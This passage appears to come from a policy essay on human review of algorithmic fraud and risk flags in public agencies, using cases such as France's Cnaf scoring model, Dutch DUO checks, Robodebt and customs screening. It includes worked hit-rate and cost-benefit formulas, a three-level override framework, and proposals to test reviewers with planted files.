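Laboratory experiments support Green more strongly than the two child protection studies do. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, describes one experiment in which people changed their predictions after algorithmic advice in only 7% of cases. In another study, which Green co-wrote, the advice made people more accurate, but they still did worse than the algorithm alone. Participants in such experiments usually get a short summary of a case, so they have little or no information that the algorithm lacks, whereas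 the social workers knew what the caller had said.

Results from the courts vary a lot. *Man and machine* reports that judges followed a tool's recommendations 70% of the time in one trial, while other research found that people often overrode them. Research from 2025 found that some judges did better than the algorithm. The review also cites a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies, but its evidence is weak by its own rating because more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. It is therefore hard to generalize reliably about overrides, which is a good reason to test them in each authority.

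People may also follow advice selectively. In two experiments in the Netherlands, participants received a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. They did not trust an algorithm's prediction more than a human expert's. But in the second experiment, they were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. A third experiment, with 1,345 Dutch civil servants, did not find this pattern, possibly because the childcare benefits scandal shortly before it had made officials more careful. If reviewers behave as in the second experiment, they will remove false flags for some groups and confirm them for others.

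Green also argues that an authority that expects many overrides should improve its algorithm or stop using it. That is right for automatic measures such as debt notices, but too strict for selecting cases to check. When violations are rare, most of the cases that even a good model flags contain no violation, and the authority finds out which ones by checking them. His requirement of public approval would not always help either. DUO's criteria were public for years, and there is no sign that parliament warned about them. Test results that broke down the home visits by group would have been harder to overlook.

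### Cnaf's unchecked files

Under Cnaf's 2018 model, 37% of files scoring 0.9 or more went a year without a check. That figure alone does not prove that inspectors used their judgment, because very different practices can produce it. Two imaginary offices with 100 such files each illustrate this.

| What happened to the file | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| An inspector checked it | 63 | 63 |
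| A recent check ruled out another one | 25 | 2 |
| The inspectors ran out of time | 12 | 3 |
| An inspector read it and decided against a check | 0 | 32 |

In Office A, the score, the calendar and the number of staff determine everything, while inspectors in Office B reject about a third of the files they read.

Other figures from Cnaf make its practice look more like Office A's. Inspectors check nearly everyone in the top 1%, so most of the unchecked files must rank lower. In 2024, the model led to about 160,000 checks, enough to cover 1.2% of households, so inspectors would have run out of time about that far down the list.

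The working group of Cnaf's ethics committee wants to repeat the measurement once the new model has been in use for a few months. Cnaf planned to extend the minimum gap between two checks of the same household from 12 or 18 months to 24 months, starting in March 2026. Under the longer gap, officials will be unable to check more of the high-scoring files, so the share of unchecked files may well rise even if officials' judgment stays the same.

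### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose software flags 1,000 cases, of which 250 contain an error and 750 do not. Before any inspection, an official reviews each flag at a desk. A careful reviewer removes 60% of the false flags and, by mistake, 10% of the correct ones. That leaves 300 false flags and 225 correct ones, so 43% of the remaining flags are correct, compared with 25% before. Another reviewer confirms nearly every flag, removing only 2% of each kind. That leaves 980 flags, of which 25% are correct, the same share as before the review.

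If h is the share of flags that were right before the review, a the share of false flags that the reviewer lifts, and b the share of correct flags that he lifts, then:

```
hit rate after review = h*(1 - b) / (h*(1 - b) + (1 - h)*(1 - a))
```

The hit rate rises only if a is larger than b. The number of flags an official lifts therefore does not measure the quality of those decisions. An official who lifted half of the flags by tossing a coin would look very independent but would not improve the hit rate.

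A better hit rate still has to justify the expense:

```
worth it if:  false flags lifted * F  >  correct flags lifted * M  +  all flags * R
```

Suppose a check costs the authority €150 and the person checked €100, so the cost of an unnecessary check, F, is €250. A check that reveals an error brings in €1,500. If the reviewer lifts a correct flag, the authority misses the error and loses that €1,500, but the €250 for the check is saved, so the net loss, M, is €1,250. Reviewing one flag costs €20, which is R.

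| | Careful reviewer | Reviewer who confirms nearly everything |
|---|---|---|
| False flags lifted | 450 | 15 |
| Correct flags lifted | 25 | 5 |
| Saved on unnecessary checks | €112,500 | €3,750 |
| Lost on missed errors | €31,250 | €6,250 |
| Cost of the review | €20,000 | €20,000 |
| Result | €61,250 gained | €22,500 lost |

The second reviewer would do slight harm even if his time cost nothing. The careful reviewer is worth having if a review costs less than about €81 per flag. In concurrent control, that cost includes the delay, because everyone flagged waits for the review, even those whose flags the reviewer upholds. If the wait costs each trader €70, the full cost is €90 and the authority should send the cases straight to inspection.

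The result also depends on what a mistake costs. If missing an error costs more than €3,700, even the careful reviewer does more harm than good with these figures. An official who lifts one correct flag in ten should therefore not decide whether to inspect a shipment that the software has flagged and that may contain explosives. For an automatic measure, a false flag usually costs much more. If a wrongly blocked invoice costs a company €2,000 and the other figures stay the same, a review can cost more than €800 and still be worthwhile.

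A stricter cut-off is another way to remove false flags, and it needs no staff. In the earlier tax-office example, it removed 80% of the false flags but also 37.5% of the correct ones. With the costs used here, the gain would be about €33,000. The careful reviewer does better only if a review costs less than about €48.

An authority cannot work out a and b from its records alone, because it doesn't know whether a lifted flag was correct unless someone checks the case anyway. It therefore needs to check a random sample of cases whose flags were lifted. For the careful reviewer, about 5% of these cases would contain an error, compared with 43% of the cases he kept flagged. For the other reviewer, both figures would be 25%.

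### Three levels of override

If a bad rule caused a flag, an official who lifts it helps one person, but the rule will go on flagging others. Under Robodebt, tribunals set aside individual debts while the department went on averaging other people's income. An authority therefore needs people who can override the result in a single case, people who can suspend a rule or model, and someone who can stop the whole system.

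| | Single case | Rule or model | Whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the official can do | Lift a flag, add a case or stop a measure | Suspend a rule, change a cut-off or return to an earlier version | Stop all scoring or all automatic measures |
| Time | Enough to read the file and ask a question | Regular hours set aside for looking at patterns | A deadline for deciding after an alarm |
| Information | The original documents and the reason for the flag | Hit rates, overrides and complaints for each rule | Error rates, audit findings and court rulings |
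| Authority | Freedom to disagree without risking a bad appraisal | Power to act the same day | Independence from managers whose targets depend on the system |
| Recorded reason | The fact that changed the result | The pattern that showed the fault | The limit that the system exceeded |
| Test with planted errors | Invented files with wrong flags | A faulty rule or data feed in a copy of the system | A drill with a simulated failure and a switch to the fallback |

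The middle level is easy to neglect because a single file doesn't reveal the pattern. When 50 officials each lift a flag for the same reason, each may think the case is an exception. Software can count the recorded reasons and alert whoever is responsible for the rule. After Ukraine widened SMKOR's criterion for suspicious sales in October 2022, one official with daily figures and the power to suspend the change could have protected more companies in a week than a regional commission could in months.

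An authority can stop a whole system only if it knows what it will do instead, because declarations keep arriving. A customs service can fall back on its mandatory rules and a larger random draw. If a system takes automatic measures, the authority can suspend them until an official has looked at each case. The authority should set the limits for stopping in advance, because a manager who has promised savings from the system will otherwise find reasons to wait. For example, it could decide that debt notices stop if more than 5% of those in a random sample are wrong.

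### Why officials must be able to add cases

Officials who can only lift flags cannot act on cases the software misses. A model learns from past violations, so it is likely to give a low score to a new kind of fraud. A customs officer may hear from a colleague at another port that smugglers have started to hide cigarettes in shipments of garden furniture, long before this shows up in the data. Geourjon and colleagues want a separate route for such suspicions because it covers new risks, but warn that too many of them cancel out the benefits of scoring. The workers in Allegheny County were also better at spotting scores that were too low than scores that were too high, so officials may contribute most by adding flags.

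DUO's experience shows the danger of letting officials choose whom to check. An authority can limit this danger by reserving a fixed number of checks for officials' own choices and requiring a written reason before each one. It should also compare how often officials select different groups for these checks and what they find.

In the customs service with 500 checks a day, officers might choose 20 of the 300 checks that would otherwise go to the highest-scoring declarations. Their choices would replace the lowest-scoring of those 300 declarations, so the service should compare the officers' hit rate with the rate for the declarations they replace, perhaps 10%, rather than with the average of 20%. If officers found violations in 60 of their 400 checks in a month, or 15%, their hunches would be worth the staff time.

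### Testing the reviewers

The fault in Allegheny County tested the workers by accident. An authority can run the same kind of test deliberately by planting invented files among the real ones, much as airports project images of weapons onto luggage X-rays to see whether screeners notice. Some planted files should contain a wrong figure, and others should contain correct figures and a letter giving an innocent explanation. Some should be correctly flagged, since reviewers could otherwise pass by lifting every flag that looks odd. A few should contain an obvious violation but have no flag, to test whether officials add cases. The software has to remove the planted files before anyone sends a letter or blocks a payment.

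With 50 planted false flags, a reviewer who catches 60% of false flags on average would usually score between 46% and 74%. That is too imprecise to rank individual officials, but precise enough to identify someone who confirms every flag. Pooled results for a whole office would show whether reviewers do worse late in the day or on cases with certain surnames.

How an authority organises the review also affects the results. Green cites experiments in which people made better use of an algorithm's advice if they had to form their own opinion before seeing it. An official could read the file, note whether a check seems necessary and only then see the score. This takes longer, so an authority might use it for home visits and automatic measures but not for a request for one receipt.

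In Allegheny County, agreeing with a "mandatory" label was easier than disagreeing, because only disagreement needed a supervisor's approval. The "comply or explain" principle in the EU's new customs code has the same weakness. An authority could also ask officials for their reasons in a random sample of the cases where they agree with the system. If officials still miss most of the errors planted to test them, even with more time and better information, the authority should stop telling people that a human has reviewed their case.
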